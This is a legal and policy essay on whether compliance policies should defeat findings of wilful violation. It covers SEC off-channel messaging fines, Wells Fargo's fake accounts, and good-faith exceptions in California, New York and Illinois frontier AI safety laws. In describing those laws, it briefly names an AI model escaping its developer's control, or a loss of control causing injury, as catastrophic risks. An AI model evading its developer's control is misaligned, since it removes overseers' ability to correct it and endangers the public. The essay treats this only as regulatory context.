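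The SEC began penalizing firms over these "off-channel" messages in December 2021, starting with JPMorgan. The bank was fined $200 million, and 16 Wall Street firms were fined a total of $1.1 billion in 2022, according to the trade news site Finance Magnates. In August 2024, 26 more firms agreed to pay $392.75 million, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel. A January 2025 round brought in $63.1 million from 12 firms (breakdown in Simpson Thacher, 2025). The SEC says it has brought 95 actions over such messages since fiscal 2022 and obtained $2.3 billion in penalties (reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026).

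The SEC's orders typically found that the firm had "willfully" violated the recordkeeping rules and had also failed reasonably to supervise its staff. "Willfully" had the weak meaning from *Wonsover*, so the SEC did not have to show that anyone knew the messages were illegal, and a violation could be wilful even if the firm had banned texting. A firm that fought the charge might have cited *Robare*, arguing that failing to keep a record is an omission and that a firm which forbids such messages does not intend to omit them from its records. The firms settled, so no court ruled on that argument.

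The wilful label also had milder consequences for the firms than it might have. Findings like these would normally restrict a firm's role in some securities offerings. When 16 firms settled in February 2024, the SEC issued a separate order that let them continue in that role, according to Global Relay's *16 firms agree to settle charges for off-channel comms recordkeeping lapses*.

How a firm treated its policy made more difference to the penalty. IQ-EQ, which provides compliance services to investment funds, compared the orders in one round. Most of the advisers paid between $4 million and $8.5 million, but one paid $11 million on the same basic facts. The only difference mentioned in its order was that the firm had caught a partner breaking the policy and had not sent the partner a written reminder. The partner kept using unapproved channels for substantive business.

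Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank, paid no penalty in September 2024, although its senior leaders were involved and its violations continued after the first cases became public. The SEC's enforcement director, quoted by PLANADVISER, said this was because the firm had taken substantial steps to comply, reported itself and fixed the problem. The outcome resembles the sentencing guidelines, under which candour can reduce a firm's fine more than its compliance programme does.

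The January 2025 round came a week before a change of administration, and the law firm White & Case suggested in *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions* that it might be the last. In April 2026 the SEC's new leadership said no direct harm to investors had been identified in the cases. The law firm Davis Polk lists these cases among matters now outside the agency's priorities.

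The rules may also change. Edwards (2026) reports in *AI Heightens Old Compliance Risks For Investment Advisers* that two industry groups, in a May 2026 letter, cited the campaign as evidence that advisers' recordkeeping rules do not suit modern technology. On 30 November, Corso (2026) reported in *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers* that the SEC had told the White House it could soon propose a lighter version of the rules.

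The lack of identified harm is weaker evidence than it sounds, because examiners use these records to find harm, and the missing messages might have shown some. The criticism is stronger against the size of the penalties. A firm that banned the practice but enforced the ban imperfectly seems less blameworthy than "willfully" suggests to readers unfamiliar with *Wonsover*.

### Wells Fargo's sales goals

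Between 2002 and 2016, staff in Wells Fargo's retail division, the Community Bank, opened millions of accounts that customers had not authorised. They forged signatures, moved customers' money between accounts to make new ones look active, and changed phone numbers so that the bank's surveys would not reach the people affected.

The bank's rules prohibited all of this. In its 2012 statement of values, the bank said that it started with what customers needed, and it had trained staff in honest selling since 2002. Staff could report misconduct to an ethics hotline. At a two-day workshop in San Diego in mid-2014, the bank told dozens of employees not to create fake accounts, according to The New York Times' *Wells Fargo Warned Workers Against Sham Accounts, but ‘They Needed a Paycheck’* (2016). Between 2011 and 2016, it dismissed more than 5,300 people for sales violations involving customers.

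Wells Fargo's sales goals conflicted with its policies. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the bank's independent directors, describes how managers ranked branches and regions against each other and, in some areas, called several times a day for sales figures. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a quarterly bonus of $250, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Dismissed employees mentioned pressure more often than bonuses, and many staff feared losing their jobs if they missed their goals.

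The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, later brought a case against Claudia Russ Anderson, the division's chief risk officer. Together, the directors' report and OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) show how far the bank's practice had drifted from its rules:

| On paper | In practice |
|---|---|
| Sell customers only what they need | Leaders called their sales plans "50/50" because they expected only half the regions to meet them |
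| Investigate reports of misconduct | Of 10,964 allegations that a screening team handled in 2014, it passed 693 to investigators |
| Monitor accounts for faked deposits | From July 2014 to March 2015, the monitoring threshold flagged about four employees a month |
| Audit bonus plans for bad incentives | In 2012, auditors relied mainly on the plan documents and did not interview bankers |

The bank had known about the conflict for years. In August 2004 an internal investigator reported that staff felt they could not meet their goals without cheating and feared dismissal if they missed them. Cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. The investigator recommended that the bank consider reducing or scrapping the goals. The report went to the chief auditor and an in-house employment lawyer, among others, but the directors found no evidence that it went any higher.

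Senior managers had other warnings. In October 2012 Anderson herself asked a colleague why the head of the division was preparing a plan "that we know isn't attainable". The email appears in the Department of Justice's 2020 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the bank, under which prosecutors agreed to drop the matter if the bank kept to its terms. Wells Fargo admitted in the agreement that the division's leaders had regarded dishonest sales as a cost of doing business until about 2015. The directors' report is less critical of these leaders, concluding that they probably kept information from the board to fix the problem in their own way, not to encourage misconduct.

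When the chief executive learned in 2013 that the bank was firing about 1 percent of the division's staff each year for sales violations, he took it as proof that the other 99 percent were honest. But the figure counted only those who had been caught, and the bank replaced them with people who faced the same goals. The board did not learn the total number of dismissals until the bank settled with regulators in September 2016.

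Wells Fargo paid $3 billion in 2020 to settle the criminal investigation and two related civil cases. It accepted responsibility under US law for the acts of its officers and employees, and admitted facts sufficient to prove that it had falsified bank records and misused customers' identities. Its rules against such conduct were not a defence, just as Western International's instructions had not been in *Hilton Hotels*. Prosecutors did give it credit for cooperating and for its later reforms.

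Anderson's case shows how a firm's policies can count against an individual. The OCC accused her of failing to offer "credible challenge" to the sales goals, and she objected that nobody had defined the term. The Comptroller answered that the bank's policies defined it and assigned the duty to her, and that she had admitted having that duty. He also found that in 2015 she had not told examiners about the monitoring thresholds, although they had asked how the bank detected faked deposits. The bank had changed those thresholds twice in the previous year, and he considered the changes clearly relevant to the examination. He found that she had acted recklessly and with wilful disregard, fined her $10 million and banned her from banking.

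No court ruled on those findings, because the OCC settled for no fine later in 2025, shortly before argument in her appeal, as reported in American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*. The agency told Banking Dive that each of its cases against the bank's former executives had been warranted. The decision is therefore a useful guide to how a regulator reads internal policies, but weak authority on what the law requires of a risk officer.

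Anderson also argued that her controls had reduced the misconduct. The directors' figures partly support her, since reported allegations fell from 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013 to 958 in the first quarter of 2016. But the growth in sales goals slowed over the same period, which could explain the fall equally well. The Comptroller thought the record did not show any decrease. The bank abolished the goals in October 2016.

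### Why cheap policies attract firms

Wells Fargo spent heavily on training, monitoring and investigations but did not change the sales goals that undermined them. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), had already explained why the law might encourage this. Courts and regulators reward firms for having compliance programmes, but they cannot easily tell afterwards whether a programme worked. Its outward signs, such as a code of conduct, a training course and a hotline, are easy to copy. A firm that profits from breaking the law can therefore pay for these and continue to profit from its violations.

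Suppose a violation earns a firm $3 million, regulators catch one violation in five, and the fine is $20 million. The expected fine is $4 million, so the firm would expect to lose $1 million by breaking the law. A compliance programme that exists only on paper costs $200,000 and, if a tribunal believes it is real, reduces the fine by 60 percent to $8 million. The expected fine drops to $1.6 million, so a reduction meant to reward compliance gives the firm an expected profit of $1.2 million from the violation. If tribunals recognise the programme as a sham half the time, the firm only breaks even on average.

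Krawiec adds that managers may benefit from a violation while shareholders bear most of the cost, so a compliance programme that exists only on paper can suit managers even when it is bad for the firm. She accepts that most managers probably want to obey the law. But under her theory honest firms also lose, because they must pay for the same visible programme as other firms to avoid harsher treatment if something goes wrong.

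Her account of where these standards come from suggests that opinion shopping is a small part of a larger problem. Legislatures leave gaps in the law, and lawyers, consultants and compliance staff advise firms on how to fill them. These advisers tend to favour readings that suit their clients and increase demand for their own services. One reading spreads until it becomes normal practice, and courts that lack the expertise to question it then approve it. Firms do not need to shop for a convenient opinion when the whole profession already holds one. *The T.J. Hooper* gives courts a basis for rejecting such a consensus, but only if they notice a problem with it.

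Krawiec cites the sentencing guidelines as an example of business influence. Early drafts offered no credit for compliance programmes, and the Sentencing Commission added it after business groups lobbied for it. Judges have hardly ever awarded that credit, so a programme that exists only on paper is more likely to help a company earlier, when prosecutors decide whether to bring charges.

The theory underestimates how hard it is to keep a paper programme under control. A hotline produces dated complaints, and investigators write reports that can be subpoenaed. Compliance staff, like the outside advisers Krawiec describes, are self-interested, and protecting their careers can lead them to demand that managers take the programme seriously. An employee who objects to a practice is in a stronger position if she can point to a written rule against it.

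Wells Fargo's programme did all of this to some extent. By 2015 the hotline supplied about 80 percent of the allegations that reached the screening team. The head of corporate security repeatedly sent senior managers figures showing that cases were increasing. Prosecutors later used internal emails and reports to show what the division's leaders had known. Records like these change the expected return on a paper programme. If a tribunal that recognises the programme as a sham also treats it as proof of wilfulness and doubles the fine to $40 million, the firm in the example loses $2 million on average instead of breaking even.

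Records deter a firm only if they are likely to reach someone willing to act on them, and people inside Wells Fargo had good reason to keep quiet. Birinder Kaur Shankar, a sales representative in Colorado, said she had reported her managers to the ethics hotline in 2013. The bank dismissed her, and in July 2014 she filed a retaliation complaint with OSHA, which also handles whistleblower complaints, according to Fortune (2016). The bank kept its sales goals for twelve years after the investigator's 2004 report, and dropped them only after a newspaper investigation, a lawsuit by the city of Los Angeles and settlements with its regulators.

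## Whether the law should let a policy defeat a wilfulness finding

Wells Fargo's rules, training and dismissals did not stop its staff from opening unauthorised accounts. A legislator might conclude from this that compliance policies should count for nothing when a tribunal grades fault. The opposite view, that a reasonable policy should rule out a wilful finding, rests on four premises:

1. A firm that tried to comply is less culpable than one that did not.
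2. If a policy can defeat a wilful finding, more firms will adopt one.
3. Those policies reduce violations.
4. Tribunals can tell working policies from sham ones.

Someone who cares only about giving firms the punishment they deserve needs the first and fourth premises, while someone who cares only about reducing violations needs the second, third and fourth.

### Whether trying to comply makes a firm less culpable

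Wilfulness concerns a particular violation, and a firm's general efforts are weak evidence of whether that violation was wilful. The tax partner who knew about the three incomplete files is just as much to blame even though the firm had trained its preparers.

But the violator may instead be a junior preparer who skips the check despite instructions that the firm seriously tried to enforce. US vicarious liability treats the firm as if it shared her state of mind, yet few people would think it as blameworthy as a firm whose partners had told her to skip the check. The premise seems right when an employee defies the people who run the firm, but not when they knew about the violation.

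Careful firms often need no special defence. Where the law requires knowledge or recklessness, a policy is already evidence against the charge, and Dayton Tire avoided a wilful finding even though it had made only a fairly weak inquiry. A separate defence would change the outcome mainly where the law attributes a disobedient employee's wilfulness to the firm, or where "wilful" means only intending the act, as it did in the SEC's cases over messages on private phones.

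*Corporate Liability Standards*, an economic analysis of corporate crime, largely sets culpability aside. It assumes that courts should not usually inquire into a company's state of mind, and compares liability rules by what they lead companies to do. On that approach, whether a policy should defeat a wilfulness finding depends entirely on the other three premises.

### Whether the defence gets firms to look for violations

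Fear of liability already gives firms a reason to adopt policies, and the Ninth Circuit relied on that fear in *Hilton Hotels*. If it is enough, a defence would reduce firms' liability without leading more of them to adopt policies.

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, found a flaw in this reasoning, and Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, developed a general theory from it. They distinguish two kinds of compliance work. Preventive measures, such as locked storerooms, double signatures and sensible bonus plans, make violations harder or less rewarding. Policing measures, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, make violations more likely to be discovered.

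Strict liability encourages firms to prevent violations, because they avoid a fine for each one they prevent. Its effect on monitoring is mixed. Monitoring deters some employees from committing violations, which reduces the firm's expected fines, but it also makes the authorities more likely to learn of the violations that still happen, since they can subpoena the firm's records. If the second effect is larger, a firm that wants to minimise its costs will not monitor.

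In Arlen and Kraakman's example, five employees break the law if the firm does not monitor, and the authorities have a one in five chance of catching each violation. If the firm monitors, only three employees break the law, but the chance of catching each violation rises to one in two. Suppose also that each violation does $1 million of harm, the fine is $5 million and monitoring costs $1 million.

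| | No monitoring | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 5 | 3 |
| Chance of a fine for each | 20% | 50% |
| Expected fines | $5 million | $7.5 million |
| Cost of monitoring | None | $1 million |
| Firm's total cost | $5 million | $8.5 million |

Monitoring would cost $1 million and prevent $2 million of harm, but the firm saves $3.5 million by not doing it. Raising the fine to $10 million per violation would increase that saving to $6 million, because the firm's costs would be $10 million without monitoring and $16 million with it.

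Now suppose the law reduces the fine to $2 million for firms that monitor properly. A firm that monitors expects to pay $3 million in fines plus $1 million for monitoring, or $4 million in total. That is less than the $5 million it expects to pay if it does nothing, so it monitors. The reduction is 60 percent, as in the earlier example from the sentencing guidelines.

The two fines come from one formula in Arlen and Kraakman's theory, the harm divided by the chance of detection. For a harm of $1 million, the fine is $5 million if the chance of detection is one fifth and $2 million if it is one half. In both cases the firm expects to pay $1 million per violation, the same as the harm, so it gains from monitoring exactly when monitoring prevents more harm than it costs.

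The gap between the fines may have to be wider for two reasons. The first is that employees may be unable to see whether the firm is monitoring them. If they believe the firm's announcement that it will monitor, only three will offend, and the firm can then quietly drop the monitoring and expect fines of $3 million instead of a total cost of $4 million. Employees who expect this will not believe the announcement. In this example, the announcement is credible only if the full fine exceeds about $6.7 million.

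The second is that a firm which finds a violation must prefer reporting it to hiding it. Suppose reporting costs the firm $2 million for certain, and the authorities would find an unreported violation only one time in five. If the full fine is $5 million, hiding the violation has an expected cost of $1 million. Reporting is cheaper only if the full fine exceeds $10 million.

This model leaves out another reason for firms not to look for violations, which is that knowing about past violations can turn the next one from careless to wilful. Wilful blindness doctrine does not cover firms that simply never check. A law can reduce this incentive by protecting firms that correct what they find, as HIPAA partly does with its 30-day window.

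The model assumes that firms try to maximise profit, but managers may not do so if shareholders pay the fines. Arlen and Kraakman answer that this problem weakens every kind of corporate penalty without changing which kind is best. They propose adding penalties or rewards for individuals.

The theory supports a narrower version of the second premise, that the law has to reward firms for looking for violations and reporting them, not merely for having a policy. Evidence on whether firms respond is limited. The U.S. Sentencing Commission found that the share of sentenced organisations with any compliance programme stayed below 20 percent until fiscal 2018 and reached 58 percent in fiscal 2021. Credit for programmes dates from 1991, so it probably does not explain a jump that came so much later. The figures also cover only convicted organisations, of which there were 90 in 2021. A rising share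 could mean that programmes have spread, or that more of them are failing.

### Whether policies reduce violations

The third premise is an empirical claim that researchers have tested less often than the money spent on compliance would suggest. McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers, in *Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality* (2002), tested it directly by comparing companies' ethics programmes with their records of OSHA violations. They did not find that companies with programmes broke the law less. Of the company characteristics they controlled for, only financial performance was significantly related to violations, and companies with declining profits had more of them.

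This result is discouraging, but a workplace-safety record is an odd test of a general ethics programme. A code of conduct about gifts and conflicts of interest will not prevent hazards such as an unguarded press. Courts that ask whether procedures fit the specific risk would also have expected little from such a code. Companies with dangerous operations may also be more likely to adopt ethics programmes, which would hide any benefit.

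In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined when firms keep their promises to regulate themselves. They studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

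Both findings raise problems for a defence based on policies. Firms with a history of violations have the most to gain from such a defence, and their promises are the least reliable. A policy adopted to escape a penalty may also work less well than one adopted because managers want to comply. This second point is more speculative, because the general availability of a defence puts much less pressure on a firm than a regulator's threat against a particular plant.

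The broadest evidence comes from *Compliance Management Systems* (Coglianese and Nash, 2021), a review of research on the checklist-like processes that managers use to track legal duties. These systems, used by firms in fields as different as aviation and finance, assign responsibility for each duty and prompt managers to correct failures. Coglianese and Nash found that firms with certain systems had fewer violations, but the effects seemed modest. They also concluded that compliance in large organisations depends on managers' attitudes and culture as well as on the checklists.

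Even the modest effect may be due only partly to compliance programmes. Managers who care about the law are more likely to set one up, and their firms would probably have fewer violations than others even without it. To separate the programme's effect from the managers' diligence, researchers would need to compare similar firms that had or lacked programmes for reasons unrelated to diligence. A new law that required programmes at only some of the firms would allow such a comparison.

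The third premise is therefore plausible for programmes that target a known risk under an active regulator, but doubtful for the average policy. This justifies some reward for firms that carry out such programmes, but not treating the existence of a programme as a sign that violations are rare.

### Whether tribunals can recognise a sham

Employment discrimination cases provide the best evidence on how judges treat formal policies. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999 for cases in which a judge inferred non-discrimination from the mere presence of a grievance procedure, anti-harassment policy or similar structure, without asking whether it worked. Such deference became more common over time, as judges followed employers in treating these structures as signs of compliance.

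A companion study by Krieger, Best and Edelman, using the same data, found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on such structures uncritically. The pattern was especially strong in opinions by liberal judges, so simple sympathy for employers is unlikely to explain it.

Some of those employers may have deserved to win, because a firm with a good grievance procedure may well discriminate less. A judge who had already decided for the employer might also have mentioned its policy only as an extra reason, in which case the policy did not cause the result. But a judge who never examined whether the grievance procedure worked could not know whether it made the employer less likely to have discriminated.

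Nobody measures compliance well, which is part of the difficulty. A firm's own managers struggle to assess what they get for their spending on compliance (Soltes 2018, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs*), and a tribunal has less information than they do.

The sentencing data are weak evidence that judges are too strict. Only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced in 30 years received credit for an effective programme, but most could not have received it because judges did not apply the fine formula to them. They applied it to only 2,421, partly because it excludes environmental crimes and most food and drug offences. Only 398 of the 4,946 are known to have had any programme.

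Prosecutors' choices bias the count further. Since 1999 the Justice Department has told prosecutors to consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it, so firms with good programmes are less likely to reach a sentencing judge. Suppose 1,000 firms commit crimes and 300 of them have good programmes. If prosecutors secure convictions against 3 of those 300 and 350 of the other 700, judges will see a good programme in less than 1 percent of cases, although 30 percent of the offenders had one. The same count would result if good programmes were rare or if judges failed to recognise them.

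The 11 successes offer little guidance on what judges look for. Seven of these organisations also received extra culpability points because managers had taken part in the crime or tolerated it, and none had reported its offence to the authorities. The U.S. Sentencing Commission could not explain how their programmes met its criteria, because the reports prepared for the judges did not fully describe the programmes.

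Uncertainty about credit matters even if the judges were right every time, because a firm decides whether to monitor long before it knows how a tribunal will rule. In the earlier example, with fines of $5 million and $2 million, the firm monitors only if it thinks it has more than about a 78 percent chance of getting the lower fine. A firm that noticed how rarely judges grant the credit might not monitor, though it could still hope to persuade a prosecutor.

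Prosecutors may be better judges of compliance programmes than courts are. By 2022 the Justice Department's Fraud Section had a specialist unit that included former compliance and defence lawyers. But when prosecutors decide not to charge a company, they produce no judgment that other firms can learn from or critics can check.

Arlen and Kraakman are more optimistic about courts, at least where compliance leaves a physical trace. A judge can check a brokerage's claim that it taped every call by comparing its library of recordings with its telephone records. Judging how hard a reviewer looked for fraud is much more difficult. This suggests giving credit for acts that a tribunal can verify. At the tax firm, a tribunal could verify how many files were reviewed, when they were reviewed, and what the partners did about the results.

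Some legislatures have tried to encourage firms to audit themselves without making courts judge the quality of the audits. By the end of 1996, at least 18 US states had created some form of privilege for environmental audits, which limited the use of a firm's own findings against it. Arlen and Kraakman think this is a poor trade-off because the privilege can also shield the employees who caused the violation. Even if the firm identified them, the state could not use the firm's evidence to punish them.

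### Three ways to write the rule

Under a full defence, proof of a reasonable policy rules out a wilful finding. If the firm still owes the ordinary penalty, that penalty works like the reduced fine in Arlen and Kraakman's theory, and the incentives can be sound. If the defence removes liability altogether, as it does for the UK's offence of failing to prevent fraud, three problems follow.

The firm no longer pays for the violations it fails to prevent. In the example, three violations still occur despite monitoring, and they cause $3 million of harm. A business that earned $2.5 million before fines and monitoring costs would stay open, though the public would be better off if it closed.

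Under a full defence, firms will also pay for monitoring that hardly works. Suppose monitoring cost $1 million and prevented only a tenth of the violations, averting $500,000 of harm. With the reduced fine of $2 million, the firm would expect to pay $5.5 million if it monitored and $5 million if it did not, so it would sensibly decline. With a full defence, it would buy the monitoring, because spending $1 million would save it $5 million in fines. This is a realistic danger because the measured effects of compliance systems are modest.

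Finally, the firm loses its reason to fix causes that no tribunal would spot. For example, courts find it hard to tell a bonus plan that rewards good work from one that rewards cheating, but a firm that still pays for each violation has a reason to find out which kind its own plan is.

The sentencing guidelines treat a policy only as mitigation, which avoids the worst of this. A firm whose sham policy fools the tribunal gets a smaller fine instead of immunity. But the firm is still found wilful, and the reduction does not remove the other consequences of that finding, such as an extra year of back pay or disqualification from parts of the securities business. The first premise implies that the finding itself is unjust when the firm really enforced its policy and an employee defied it.

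A rebuttable presumption falls between the two. If a firm proved that it looked for violations and acted on what it found, its violation would count as not wilful unless the regulator proved that someone in charge knew of it or ignored a warning. The sentencing guidelines contain a presumption against the organisation. A small organisation whose leaders took part in the offence once lost any chance of credit for its compliance programme. Since 2004 the leaders' involvement has only created a presumption that the programme was ineffective, which the organisation can try to rebut.

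The table applies the three designs to the tax firm. In each row a preparer has deliberately skipped the check on three files, and the law attributes her wilfulness to the firm.

| What the firm did | Full defence | Mitigation only | Rebuttable presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed files and disciplined offenders | Not wilful | Wilful, with a smaller fine | Not wilful |
| Wrote a policy and never enforced it | Not wilful if the tribunal is satisfied with the document | Wilful, with a smaller fine if the tribunal is satisfied with the document | Wilful, because the firm cannot prove any reviews |
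| Reviewed files, but a partner knew about these three | Not wilful, unless the defence has an exception | Wilful, perhaps with a smaller fine | Wilful, if the regulator can prove what the partner knew |

The presumption works best here partly because its conditions are stricter. If a legislature wrote the same conditions into a full defence, the remaining difference would be who has to prove what the partner knew. The firm holds the emails, which is a reason to put the burden on the firm. But it is hard to prove that nobody knew something, and a regulator with subpoena powers can get the emails too, so a presumption seems fairer where the regulator has those powers. The presumption would achieve little if a written policy and a training record were enough to trigger it, since the discrimination cases suggest that many judges would look no further.

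The same presumption could be sensible under one statute and harmful under another, depending on the penalty for a violation that isn't found wilful. Employers who underpay staff usually owe double back pay even without a wilful finding, but the penalty for a serious workplace-safety violation without one is at most $16,550.

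## Good-faith exceptions and liability shields in AI law

California, New York and Illinois, the three US states that regulate the most powerful AI models, require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. None of the three has a separate penalty for wilful violations, so a developer that breaks its framework by accident faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks it on purpose. Under these laws, good faith excuses only false or misleading statements.

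Fault has a larger role in some other AI laws and bills. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model only for an intentional or negligent breach. An Illinois bill that OpenAI backed would have shielded developers from liability for mass casualties unless they had acted intentionally or recklessly.

### The same exception in three states

The three texts are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53; the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the state's RAISE Act; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315. All three cover frontier models, which are broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

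A large developer's framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For example, the model might help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. The developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework, so a developer that breaks its own rules violates state law.

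Each law also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and bans large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. All three states, in almost identical wording, exempt statements that were made in good faith and were "reasonable under the circumstances".

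A developer's belief must therefore be both honest and reasonable, as an employer's must be under section 260 of the wage law. A sincere but foolish belief, which would have been enough for Cheek, does not qualify. A respectable argument that the company's lawyers found later does not qualify either, because nobody held that belief when the company made the statement. None of the laws specifies who must prove good faith, so the burden would probably fall on the developer.

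Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. Before one release, a software fault stops a third of the tests from running, and the log wrongly shows them as complete. The staff who write the release report check the log and state that the company followed its framework. The statement is false, but the exception probably covers it, because the staff believed the log and had no reason to doubt it.

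The developer has still broken its framework by releasing the model without the tests, and the good-faith exception does not excuse that. California's exception applies only to "this subdivision", which contains just the ban on false statements, while the duty to comply with the framework is in a different subdivision. New York and Illinois arrange their texts the same way. If legislators had wanted a general good-faith defence, they could easily have put it in the penalty clause.

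SB 53's penalty clauses do not mention wilfulness, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. They set a maximum and make the amount depend on the "severity of the violation". In California's law on age signals, the same legislature graded penalties by negligence and intent. The natural reading is therefore that SB 53 imposes strict liability for breaking a framework.

A developer's state of mind could still affect the size of the fine. An Attorney General might argue that skipping the tests to meet a launch date is a more severe violation than missing them because of a software fault. The developer might answer that severity refers to the danger created, which is the same in both cases. The texts do not settle this. If a court accepts the Attorney General's reading, sound controls would reduce the fine, as they do under the federal sentencing guidelines, but would not excuse the violation.

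| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit duties |
| What the good-faith exception covers | False or misleading statements | False or misleading statements | False or misleading statements |
| Wilfulness in the penalty clause | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
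| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

Illinois's requirements take effect on staggered dates. The ban on false statements has no delayed start, so during 2027 the state can penalise a large developer for falsely claiming to follow its framework, but probably not for failing to follow it. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to smaller frontier developers, but they do not face these fines because the main penalty clause in all three states covers only large developers.

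Knowledge does matter to the duty to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident. A developer whose engineers saw the warning signs but drew no conclusion could argue that it had not yet discovered an incident, which gives it some reason not to look closely. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Engineers who had those facts could not delay the deadline by declining to interpret them, provided that their knowledge counts as the company's.

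A developer that finds a promise in its framework inconvenient can change it. All three laws require it to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The justification does not have to be reasonable, and the change can take effect before it is published. A change made after the developer has missed the tests would not excuse missing them. But a developer that dropped the promise the day before release could argue that it had complied with the framework in force. Until the change was published, outsiders would still be reading the old version, so a claim that the company "follows its published framework" could be misleading. The developer would then have to show that making the claim was reasonable.

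### How the exception entered California's bill

SB 53 was the narrower successor to a more demanding AI safety bill that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, describes a flat ban on materially false or misleading statements, with no exception for good faith. At that stage the committee was also proposing annual audits from 2030.

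The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which analyses the bill as amended on 2 September, does not mention an exception either, though this is weak evidence because the analysis is only a summary. The next amendments, on 5 September, rewrote much of the bill, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentions the exception in its account of them for a hearing on 11 September. The exception was very probably added in those last few days.

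The committee lists it among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". According to the same list, legislators had also dropped the audits, reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, abandoned a tiered scale of penalties and removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told a hearing that the safety disclosures had been "streamlined and simplified", according to a CalMatters transcript.

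The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wrote that a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error was excessive and risked "punishing good-faith developers for technical mistakes". They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, and for enforcement to focus on material failures. SB 53 became law without a correction period.

It makes sense to treat statements more leniently than broken promises. A developer describing the risks of a new model is making a forecast about a technology that nobody fully understands, and an honest forecast can be wrong. If every such error could bring a fine, lawyers would advise developers to say as little as possible, which would defeat the purpose of a transparency law. A developer has much more control over whether it runs the tests it promised.

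The distinction is less clear in practice, because following a framework also involves judgement. If a framework promises "adequate" safeguards, a developer and an Attorney General may honestly disagree about whether the developer provided them. The industry groups' request for time to correct mistakes was reasonable for a missing web page or a late summary, but that time would be of little use for a missed test once customers had the model.

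New York adopted California's wording as part of a bargain. Its legislature passed a tougher RAISE Act in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul responded by proposing what City & State New York (2025) called a complete rewrite. Legislative leaders strengthened her proposal before she signed the Act that December, on the understanding that they would largely align it with California's language the following year. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

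The New York Law Journal (2025) wrote that Hochul had sought to "dampen the sting of liability" by letting developers point to what others had done. The amended Act does not prevent a large developer from arguing that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or safety incident. This argument is of limited help against the Act's penalties, which are for failing to publish, report or follow a framework, because a developer can do all of those things without anyone else's involvement. It would be more useful in a lawsuit by people the model had harmed.

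Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, since developers of frontier models operate in all three states. A concession to opponents of one Californian bill has thus become the good-faith rule for much of the industry.

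### What the Illinois audit does to a claim of good faith

Illinois also requires third-party audits, an idea that California had dropped. Large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law's framework and transparency section, which includes the duty to follow the framework and the ban on false statements. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

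The auditor needs technical expertise in frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

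The auditor's signed report must cover, among other things:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior people to implement them and given them real authority.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It must keep the unredacted version for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

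A favourable report would help a developer whose statement later proved false. If an independent expert examined the company's testing and found substantial compliance, the company probably acted reasonably in claiming the same. But "substantially complied" is a lower standard than "complied", so a developer that reported perfect compliance would be claiming more than its auditor did. The auditor must also have seen the important facts. A developer that kept a failed test from its auditor would be in much the same position as Pentalpha, which withheld the key fact from its lawyer.

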